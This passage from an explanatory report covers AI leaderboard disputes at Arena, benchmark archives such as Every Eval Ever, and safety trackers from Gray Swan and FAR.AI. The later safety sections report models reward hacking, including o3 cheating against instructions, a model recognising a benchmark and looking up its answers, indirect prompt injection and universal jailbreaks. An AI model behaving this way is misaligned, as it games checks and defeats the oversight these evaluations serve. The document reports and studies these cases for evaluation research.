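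This distinction explains most of the argument over how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues first claimed that it could add around 100 points. Arena replied that the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objection, points out that the researchers had not separated differences in model quality from luck, and that a benchmark is meant to find the best model.

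Arena was right about that. For identical variants the two sides hardly disagree, since Singh and colleagues now calculate an excess of 17.7 points where Arena found 11. Their formula is an approximation that overestimates the excess, which is about 14 points when calculated exactly. For variants that differ, they now estimate that testing 20 gains about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten. A gain of 50 implies that the measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points. This is well above the error, so most of the gain would be real.

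Their other experiment shows that such differences are plausible. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had performed about equally well in Cohere's own tests scored 1,059 and 1,097 on Arena, with nine models ranked between them. A gap that large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred. However, this is a single pair from one company, so it is weak evidence of how much Meta's variants differed.

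A model that really improves on Arena has become better at pleasing Arena's voters, as the customized Maverick showed. Developers who can test many variants there also have an advantage. In one of the researchers' simulations, a company whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing several and releasing the best, while the rival submits only one. If the winning model keeps its lead as new votes come in, the ranking is correct about the two products, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge which company was better at building models.

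### Who gets the users' questions

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model receives every question Arena sends to that model, so testing more variants brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to a combined 83 models that anyone can download under restricted licenses, and 8.9% to 41 models with fully open licenses.

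Arena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because they use different definitions of "open". The researchers' 8.8% covers only fully open models, while their two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

They also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On the day after its release, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles they sampled, while the highest daily figure for a model from the small company Reka was five in 151. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a free chat service, but the practice gives the leading companies more data for improving their next models.

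Arena questions are useful for training because some of them recur. In January 2025, 7.3% of the questions Cohere had received through Arena in December came up again word for word. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o compared the copy's answers with those of a small Llama model and chose the better one each time. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the copy with the most Arena data did slightly worse than the one with none.

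The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of 112%. If people voted the way GPT-4o did, the rise would be worth about 200 rating points. Arena rejects the comparison because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. ArenaHard's rankings have matched Arena's closely, but that doesn't guarantee a model trained on Arena's questions would gain as much with real voters. The experiment is good evidence that the data help with questions of this kind, but weak evidence of how many points a leading company could gain.

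Arena also stops showing older models. By April 2025 it had officially retired 47 of its 243 models, but the researchers counted 205 that hardly appeared in battles any more. These included 80% of the proprietary models, 87.8% of the downloadable ones with restricted licenses and 89% of the fully open ones.

A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions users asked while it was active. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would now have too low a rating. The ratings of its former opponents can be wrong too. The researchers simulated four models while the mix of tasks changed, and removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. They used invented win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on Arena.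 LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, published under an earlier company name, confirms that old battles against retired models still count. Counting them keeps old and new models linked, but it also keeps the old mix of questions in the ratings.

### Which disputes remain

Some of the disagreements have ended. Arena complained that the researchers had left out the intervals for the two identical Aya models, and the paper now includes them. Arena also denied having an "unstated policy" on private testing, pointing to the rules for unreleased models it had published in March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an early version of those rules, does allow anonymous tests of such models. But Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

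The two sides still disagree about whether every developer had the same chance. Arena says that developers can submit as many variants as it has capacity to test, and The Decoder quotes it as saying that it tries to satisfy all requests. Arena also says that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. However, Cohere submitted several of those for the study, and says it had never tested privately before. The researchers found no private models from universities. Universities may not have known about the option, or may have had nothing to test, and the data can't show which.

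Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so a company can't report the highest score it got in testing. Willison replied that this misses the most interesting point, because a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release. He is right, but the rule does stop a company from putting one variant's score on another if Arena can tell that the two are different. Arena failed to do that in time with Maverick.

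### The rules in October 2026

In September 2025, LMArena added to its policy that developers may test several variants of a model (LMArena, 2025). The policy in force in late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows this and sets no fixed limit on the number of variants. Arena gives each unreleased model an anonymous label and collects votes until the rating is stable or the developer withdraws the model. It then tells the developer the result privately and removes the model. Arena does not publish results for models that are never released.

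The rules are stricter for models that are already public. Once a test has begun, Arena will not pause or stop it, and it publishes the score whatever the result. The developer must keep the model available for at least 30 days after launch. Since 2026, a company has been able to get a public score shortly before release if it promises to release the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard and tests it again. This rule addresses what happened with Maverick.

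Arena marks the score of any model it tested privately as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes" from after its release. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to wait for 2,000 new votes, but only if a company had tested more than ten models at once. The current rule covers more models but gives no number. It also doesn't specify whether votes from before the release still count once the label is removed, and those votes can preserve part of a lucky score. Arena can exclude older votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four of its leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month, without explaining why in the changelog.

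Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, remove open and proprietary models at equal rates, show models to users more evenly and list every model it removes. Arena now publishes a list of retired models. It has also moved towards showing models more evenly. In 2025 a public model with a higher rating was more likely to appear in a battle, but now all public models typically have the same chance, with some adjustments. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave extra battles for new or leading models as an example of an adjustment, but the October version omits the example. Arena has not agreed to publish every private result or limit private variants, the two changes that would have done most to expose selective disclosure.

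### A company that ranks its customers

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which has since been renamed Arena. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that it raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a further round in October 2026, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

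In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with and said they use its evaluations to improve their models. By its own figures, annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Arena therefore depends on developers for income, unlike METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies. If Arena strictly limited private tests or required every result to be published, it might lose companies that pay for its other services.

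The company describes itself as a neutral third party, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, and nobody has shown that it changes ratings to please a customer. It publishes the code for its ratings and some of the votes, so outsiders can check part of its work. But the data that Singh and colleagues examined left out the private battles, so outsiders could not have used that data to find out how many variants a paying developer had withdrawn, or whether customers got more private tests than other developers.

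## Every Eval Ever: a shared archive of everyone's results

Arena, Epoch AI and METR each decide what goes into their own records. An archive that takes results from anyone can cover far more models, but it relies on contributors to copy scores correctly and on a host to keep it online. The owner of Papers with Code, a widely used archive of machine-learning results, shut it down in 2025. Every Eval Ever, a newer archive, collects AI test results from many sources in a single format and records more about each result.

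### How Papers with Code ended

Papers with Code started in 2018 by linking research papers to their code, and it ranked the papers' results on a leaderboard for each task. Coursera reports that the site had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Those figures date from around the time the site joined Facebook in 2019.

Anyone could add results, including a paper's authors. Tian (2019) reported in *AI Study Guide* that users could edit everything on the site and that it kept earlier versions. Readers could therefore correct wrong scores, much as on Wikipedia, but nobody had to repeat an experiment before its result appeared. Entries also contained little detail. In *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) reviewed datasets built from the site. Most listed only the task, dataset, metric and score, and all included only the best results from each paper.

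When Papers with Code joined Facebook's AI division, it promised to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut it down in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by a rival tracker, reports that the leaderboards are gone and the old web address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

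Coursera states that the data remain publicly available, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) says that some of the information cannot be fully recovered, including old leaderboards and the links outsiders had added between papers and independent versions of the code. Both accounts could be right if the surviving copies are incomplete. Even a complete copy would soon be out of date, because the people who used to add and correct results no longer have a shared place to do it.

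Hugging Face said it would continue the project, but according to López-Moreno and colleagues, its version accepts results only for models that are publicly available on its site and work with its testing software. That excludes the closed models that most people want to compare. In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team launched a separate revival under the old name. Niels reported about 3,000 results after a week in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). AI agents extract the results from papers, and Niels wrote that he was verifying them himself for now.

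### What an entry contains

Every Eval Ever also depends on Hugging Face, which hosts its data. Anyone can copy the whole archive, so the scores should survive if the company stops hosting them, but contributors would have to agree on a new host.

As of May 2026, the *Every Eval Ever* archive held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). The number of distinct models is smaller because the archive keeps the names that contributors used. Its list of the most tested models includes "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 results) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604) as separate entries, as well as "Human" (545).

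Each entry is a structured text file with up to five parts. The table shows what they might contain for an imaginary researcher who tests a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond.

| Part | What it records | Imaginary entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the score comes from a run or a document | Run by the contributor |
| Model | Developer, exact version and means of access | GPT-4o of 20 November 2024, through OpenAI's API |
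| Settings | Temperature, maximum answer length and so on | Temperature 0, maximum length missing |
| Result | Metric, score, direction and uncertainty | 50% accuracy, higher is better, standard error 3.6 points |
| Individual answers (optional) | Each question, reply and mark | A second file with 198 rows |

The direction of the scale matters because a lower score is better on some tests, such as those that measure toxic language. The source includes a label for who ran the test: the developer ("first party"), an independent party ("third party") or the contributors themselves ("self"). The last option overlaps with the other two, so a company submitting its own results could choose "first party" or "self", and a university could choose "third party" or "self". Contributors choose the label, and the automatic checks cannot verify it.

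Every entry must include the time when the contributor created it, but the time of the test is optional. An entry for a test run in 2024 may therefore have only a 2026 date, so anyone charting progress has to look up the model's release date. The creation time helps with pages that change, such as OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra, because it separates entries copied before a revision from those copied after.

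### From a test log to an accepted entry

The imaginary researcher has a log from running the test with Inspect, the UK government's testing software. The researcher first runs a converter, a program that translates the log into the archive's format. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for Inspect and two other popular harnesses, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness. Contributors have written others for public leaderboards, including those of ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis.

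The converter takes the start time, the settings and the scores from the log. It also tries to standardize the model's name. If the log lists the model as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini", the converter may find the exact dated version in the individual answers and use that instead. Such guesses can introduce errors. When the converter for the LM Evaluation Harness finds no numerical mark for an answer, it records a zero and labels the answer wrong. The total score is unaffected because the converter reads it from another file, but anyone analyzing the individual answers would count a missing mark as a failure.

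Next, the researcher gives the file a random identifier, so that runs of the same test don't overwrite one another, and puts it in a folder for that benchmark, developer and model. The researcher can check the file on their own computer with a command-line program before uploading it to Hugging Face as a proposed change.

A validation program then checks that the required fields are present and contain the right type of data, and that all the files mentioned exist. It warns about likely duplicates, meaning entries with the same model, benchmark, metric and tester, but does not reject them. Finally, one of the archive's core maintainers reviews the submission and adds it.

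### Why both LLaMA scores stay

In 2023 people noticed that LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU with HELM but 48.8 with the LM Evaluation Harness. Under the archive's rules, both scores are valid entries, each labelled with its harness.

Keeping only one of LLaMA 65B's two scores would mislead anyone who compared it with a score from the other harness. Suppose another model scores 55 with the LM Evaluation Harness. It beats LLaMA 65B by about six points under the same harness, but seems to lose by almost nine if the archive has only LLaMA's HELM score. A chart that mixed the harnesses could also show a 15-point improvement between two identical models.

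Batzner and colleagues write that if someone submitted a third score without naming the harness, the validation program would issue a warning and the maintainers would accept the entry. Users who needed to know the harness could then filter the entry out. But the same paper lists the harness as a required field, so it is unclear how the entry would pass validation.

The maintainers have the final say in contested cases, but they do not decide which of two sound methods gives the right score. In another of the paper's examples, a model's developers complain that a leaderboard tested their agent with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the entry, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run. Maintainers seek consensus on changes to the format. If they cannot reach it, they decide by majority and record the objections. Several of the paper's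 authors work at companies that develop models, including Meta and IBM, but the governance rules do not specify when a maintainer must withdraw from a dispute involving their employer.

Maintainers never change the score in an accepted entry, because researchers may already have used it, and a silent change would make their results impossible to reproduce. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new entry, and the two entries link to each other. If an entry should never have been accepted, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a reason, but they don't delete it.

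These correction rules are still a proposal, since Batzner and colleagues had yet to face a dispute over data. A smaller project has tried similar rules. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic and knowledge of Iraqi civic life, describes two published runs that scored near zero on one part of the test. One of the models did worse than random guessing on that part but well on the other, which suggested a technical failure. The researchers publicly retracted both runs, kept them on record and tested the models again. Later they improved the software, re-ran every model and marked the sound old runs as superseded rather than retracted.

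### A valid file can hold a false score

The validation program checks the form of an entry, not whether its score is true. If someone invented a score of 95% and filled in every field, the file would pass. A maintainer might notice that 95% was implausible, but the rules do not require anyone to repeat the test. Journals, laboratories and competitors check results more closely before those results enter the fusion, solar-cell and MLPerf records.

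Batzner and colleagues found honest errors of this kind when they compared official HELM results with their own runs of three older models on 14 benchmarks. On a reasoning test, Pythia-6.9B scored zero throughout in the official results. The model had produced answers, but each began with a new line, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so HELMScored them as blank. In the new run, the model's score was low but above zero.

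In another test, models must judge whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the new one each had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but no question appeared in both runs. An update to a common data-processing program had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. A researcher who matched answers by number would have compared replies to different questions. Batzner and colleagues caught the problem because their format also identifies each question by a code calculated from its text.

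In both cases they needed the individual answers. Most entries probably lack them, since 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers rarely print every answer. A user who doubts one of those scores can go back to the paper but can't investigate it in the same way without the individual answers.

### What *Evaluation Cards* found in the archive

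For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that displays the archive's results with warnings about missing information, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel is one of the Stanford researchers who questioned the Astra scores. She and several of her co-authors also worked on Every Eval Ever, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

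The analysis covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, after merging different names for the same model or test. Each share in the table has its own denominator.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Maximum answer length missing | 95.6% | The same 50,461 |
| Temperature missing | 93.9% | The same 50,461 |
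| Results from only one party | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores from different organizations more than 5% apart | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organizations |

For most tests, the basic settings are temperature and maximum answer length. Tests of AI agents need three more, including the harness and any limits on the run. None of the agent entries recorded those limits. Even an entry with all of these settings may not be enough to repeat a test, because they don't include the hardware or the random seed.

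Both developers and outsiders disclosed little, but developers disclosed less. The archive had results from both groups for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

Reuel and colleagues attribute these gaps to public reporting, which goes a little too far. A setting can be missing because nobody published it or because a converter missed it, for instance in footnotes like those under OpenAI's Astra table. The same problem affects their finding that the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the recommended documentation (three of 28 fields). Much of that documentation comes from automatically written descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The typical benchmark therefore scores badly partly because the researchers had no description to match with it.

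The finding that 98.2% of pairs have results from only one party is more reliable, though the archive may be missing second scores that have been published elsewhere. For almost every score, the archive has no second measurement for comparison. The studies of matched pairs faced the same shortage.

Where several organizations reported scores, the scores differed by more than 5% in over half of the 181 groups. No gap reached three points in Epoch AI's comparison of eight models, but that comparison used one simple test, while the 181 groups cover many tests and setups. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce a gap that large on a short test. The finding is good evidence that scores from different sources are often not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that anyone exaggerated.

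Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results from tests of AI agents, 12.5% from general tests and 0.8% from safety tests. Most results in the archive therefore come from outsiders, which is a reason to trust the archive but less of a reason to trust developers' own claims. The 0.8% could mean that outsiders test safety thoroughly, or that developers publish few safety scores in a form that contributors can collect.

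### Should an archive refuse incomplete entries?

Accepting results from everyone saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs with a mid-priced model would cost

$$230{,}000 \times \$0.96 \approx \$221{,}000.$$

They assume 1,000 questions per test and answers of about 20 tokens, and they include the cost of a second model to grade the answers. The real cost would be far higher, because reasoning models write much longer answers. No independent tester could afford to repeat everything in the archive, so if these scores weren't copied, there would usually be no record of them.

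A broad archive can also include the unflattering results that leaderboards leave out. Timmer and colleagues reexamined 43 papers from which earlier researchers had taken the 295 best results. They found 3,568 results, 1,919 of them for older or simpler methods that the papers' authors had compared with their own. Collecting such results makes weak comparisons visible. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gathers scores for methods that analyze networks. In 57.3% of the papers that used a dataset called Cornell, every elaborate method did worse than the best published result for a simple neural network. Someone who read only one of those papers might have thought the elaborate methods were better.

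But the same leaderboard might have combined results that used different metrics or testing rules, and its creators say that even people find it hard to tell which results are compatible. They exclude outliers and require the same metric, which prevents most bad matches but not all, so the 57.3% could be somewhat too high. Every Eval Ever does not combine results itself and leaves that decision to its users, who have less experience and are likely to make the same mistakes.

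The broad archive is also less useful for following the newest models. It has 4,443 results for GPT-4o, released in 2024, but only 452 for GPT-5. Academic papers take months to write and often cover the models that were available when the work began. Epoch AI's smaller collection is better for finding out how the best current models perform.

If the maintainers refused every entry that lacked a temperature or a maximum answer length, only 1,763 of the 50,461 combinations that Reuel and colleagues examined would remain, and the archive would lose almost all the developers' scores. With the incomplete entries gone, researchers could no longer measure how much information is missing. The fusion, solar and MLPerf records can enforce strict rules because people want to appear in them. A company has no such reason to fill in a form for an archive that will copy its scores anyway.

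Accepting everything also has a drawback, since contributors who leave out the settings get the same place in the archive as those who include them. A better rule would be to accept incomplete entries but leave them out of comparisons unless a user asks for them. The word "unverified" beside unreviewed MLPerf scores serves a similar purpose. Reuel and colleagues show what is missing but deliberately give no grades or pass marks, so a developer that discloses nothing gets the same warning as nearly every other entry.

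## Safety records: what is measured and what developers leave out

Safety is harder to track over time than capability, partly because "safety" covers several different measurements. Some tests measure what harm a model could help someone do, such as making a biological weapon. Others measure how well its safeguards block such requests, or how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. The results can move in opposite directions. A new model may score higher than its predecessor on a test of virus knowledge and also refuse more questions about viruses. Averaging the two scores would hide both changes.

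### Why safety scores rarely form a trend

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with simulated abuse. Anthropic admitted that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with outside tools. A developer builds its tests around its own models and software, so its results for a rival may be too harsh even if it tries to be fair.

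In another comparison that June, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring or the rules instead of doing the task. o3 did this far more than the others, often when its instructions forbade it. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The two comparisons covered different behavior, so their findings are compatible, but someone who had seen only one of them would have the wrong idea of o3.

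The scoring rule can also affect which model looks safer. In OpenAI's tests for false statements, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets six of the other 30 wrong, while a rival answers all 100 and gets 15 wrong. The first model looks safer if errors are counted as a share of all questions (6% against 15%), but the rival looks safer if they are counted as a share of questions answered (15% against 20%).

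Safeguards can change after release too. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter without changing the model's name, and anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded. Alice, a company that supplies data for such training, claims that the developer AI21 used its data to raise the resistance of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to hidden malicious instructions by 41 points. The figure is Alice's own, but retraining can make a large difference, and it can remove safeguards as well as add them. A safety entry therefore needs the test date and a description of the safeguards that were switched on.

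The hardest problem to correct is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate $m$ when it doesn't recognize the test and never when it does, and that it recognizes a share $r$ of tests. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = (1 - r)\,m.$$

If $m$ stays at 20% while $r$ rises from 10% to 60%, the measured rate falls from 18% to 8%. The model would look more than twice as safe on the chart, although it behaved no better in real use.

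Models can recognize at least some tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, describes a case that Anthropic found in its own model, Claude Opus 4.6. During a test of web research, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answers online. This is evidence that the model recognized the test, but not that it hid bad behavior, since it behaved worse after recognizing the test. A tester who can read a model's reasoning may notice remarks about being tested, but developers don't always let outsiders see the reasoning in full.

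### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 (Gray Swan, 2026). It runs the same safety tests on models from many developers and publishes the results, which anyone may reuse with attribution. The tracker has 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan developed 12 of them with Nvidia, and these cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, bias and how models interact with people. The others include tests of reward hacking, chemical and biological risks, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read.

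The company gets many of its attacks from competitions on its own Arena, which is unrelated to the Arena that ranks chatbots. More than 23,000 people have signed up there to attack AI models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. They tried to take control of an AI agent without its user noticing, and every model failed at least some of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes helped to design the competition. The American institute, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, also worked on a research paper about the results.

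Gray Swan turns such attacks into benchmarks and combines them with automated testing. The resulting tests are realistic, but they will age in a way that capability tests do not, because attackers change their methods while a mathematics problem stays just as hard. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. If Gray Swan keeps the same attacks, falling attack success rates will show only that models resist older methods, but if it replaces them, the old and new rates will measure different things.

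The launch statement gives few scores. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give more. Lower scores are better on both tests in the table.

| Test | Best reported results | Worst reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8%; Grok 4.7, 50.9% |
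| Indirect prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% |

The reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, so each is worth four points. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario in which the Claude models usually cheat and Astra doesn't. The gap between the best and worst models is a different matter. Even if a model always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest, which would make the result as uncertain as possible, the standard error for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be about

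$$\sqrt{\frac{0.628 \times 0.372}{25}} \approx 0.097,$$

or 10 points. It therefore cheats far more often than the leading models in situations like these, but the 12 points between it and Grok 4.7 could easily be luck.

The lowest score is also slightly uncertain. Gray Swan's statement gives rates of 0.7% to 9.5% for five leading models. It lists "GPT6-Astra" but not GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 0.7% may come from a different version or an earlier run. The difference hardly matters for judging the models, but two record keepers could end up with different values for the best score on the tracker's first day.

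For prompt injection, the percentage is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, as iAfrica and UA.News describe it. If every attack had the same independent chance $p$ of success, Nemotron's result would imply

$$1 - (1 - p)^{15} = 0.943, \qquad p \approx 0.17.$$

For Gemini 4 Argon, $p$ would be about 0.0016, so an attacker who made 150 attempts instead of 15 would succeed about 21% of the time. This assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. An attacker who repeated similar attempts would succeed less often, and one who learned from each failure might succeed more often. The 2.3% figure depends on how many attempts each attacker makes, so it does not mean that the model is safe from 97.7% of attackers.

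A Google model comes last in one row of the table, and two other Google models come first in the next. A company's place in a safety ranking therefore depends heavily on which models and tests the ranking includes. Because these are different models, the results don't show that any one model is good at resisting attackers and bad at following the rules.

### Different records, different conclusions

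In the tracker's prompt-injection test, models that anyone can download were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Closed models may do better partly because their developers' services add protection beyond any training. Kolter pointed out that companies that host a downloadable model themselves need to know how well it behaves by default. The comparison is fair for them, since they have no added protection unless they build it.

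Not every record supports this conclusion. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives each model one score for dangerous capability and another for safety. Downloadable and closed models got similar safety scores overall, and the downloadable ones were notably worse only on biological risks. The two records use different tests, so both may be right. A government that wanted to regulate downloadable models and an opponent of that regulation could each cite a different record.

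FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures safeguards by how much it costs to break them. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions and looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the group found these jailbreaks quickly and cheaply for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

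Cost is a useful measure because it has an everyday meaning and doesn't depend on choosing a number of attempts. But for the two models it didn't jailbreak, FAR.AI knows only that a jailbreak costs more than it spent. It also built its attacks from publicly documented techniques, which a developer can block one by one. FAR.AI accepts that passing its test doesn't make a model secure, and presents the test as a minimum that every leading model should meet.

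Reward-hacking rates vary even more between tests. According to MIRI, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in most of its attempts at an early version of one coding test. Opus 5.5's rate on Gray Swan's tracker is much lower, at 4.1%. Anthropic may well have reduced the problem, but nobody can tell by how much from two different tests, and Gray Swan's record is too new to show a trend.

### Gray Swan's customers and partner

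Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, has full editorial control and follows a published conflict-of-interest policy. That money comes from a business that depends heavily on AI developers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among its customers. When it raised $40 million in May, Gray Swan (2026) noted that 11 recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, had cited its work. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card."

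Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes, and an OpenAI model has the best reward-hacking score. This is a serious conflict of interest, but the results as a whole don't suggest favoritism towards customers, since Google DeepMind and xAI are also customers and their models have the two worst scores. The conflict is more likely to affect what Gray Swan leaves out. A company that tests models privately for their developers may learn of weaknesses it can't publish, and readers of the tracker would not know which ones.

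Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and also makes some of the models that the tracker ranks. Its models did badly at reward hacking and prompt injection, but Gray Swan lists those two tests separately from the 12 joint ones. Those two results therefore don't show whether Nvidia's models have an advantage on the tests that the company helped to develop.

Such an advantage could arise without cheating. The joint benchmarks support Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that Nvidia launched on the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) quotes Nvidia describing it as a combination of risk definitions, evaluations and "targeted post-training". Developers are supposed to use the tests to find a weakness, then train the model to remove it. As with METR's tasks, such training may raise the scores more than it improves behavior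 elsewhere. Nvidia knew the tests before its competitors did, so it had longer to prepare.

Model Risk Bench's influence extends beyond Gray Swan. The safety index from Artificial Analysis, the firm whose scores appear in the studies of matched pairs, incorporates the risk categories that Nvidia and Microsoft developed. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model cannot earn a high score by refusing everything. Nvidia also expects to buy Hugging Face, which hosts Every Eval Ever's data. Several records that look independent of one another are now connected to Nvidia, though none of this proves that Nvidia influences any score.

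### What developers report about chemical and biological tests

Developers have good reason to withhold some safety results because a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could help someone repeat it. But a developer can also use this reason to avoid scrutiny, so it matters which details are really dangerous.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares each chemical or biological benchmark in the reports with STREAM, a 28-item checklist that the three researchers had helped to write. Its items include how many questions a test has, how the developer prompted the model, how human experts scored and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Two of the three researchers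 assessed most of the tests separately, all three settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

The researchers counted an item as partly met if a report had the minimum information. Even by this standard, no benchmark in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 items that applied to it. The best benchmark in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory procedures and 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risks.

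Most of the missing information was probably not dangerous to publish. For 16 of the 23 items in the researchers' summary, at least one of the three companies had published at least the minimum for some test, so the others could probably have done the same. The Gemini report showed only that the new model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models, and left out human scores, although published ones existed. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests, and chance might explain the difference on the other three.

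That comparison is also flawed because, on a virology test, the human experts answered a harder version than the model did, which makes the model look better than it should. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a note below their chart, so anyone who copies the chart without the note will repeat the error.

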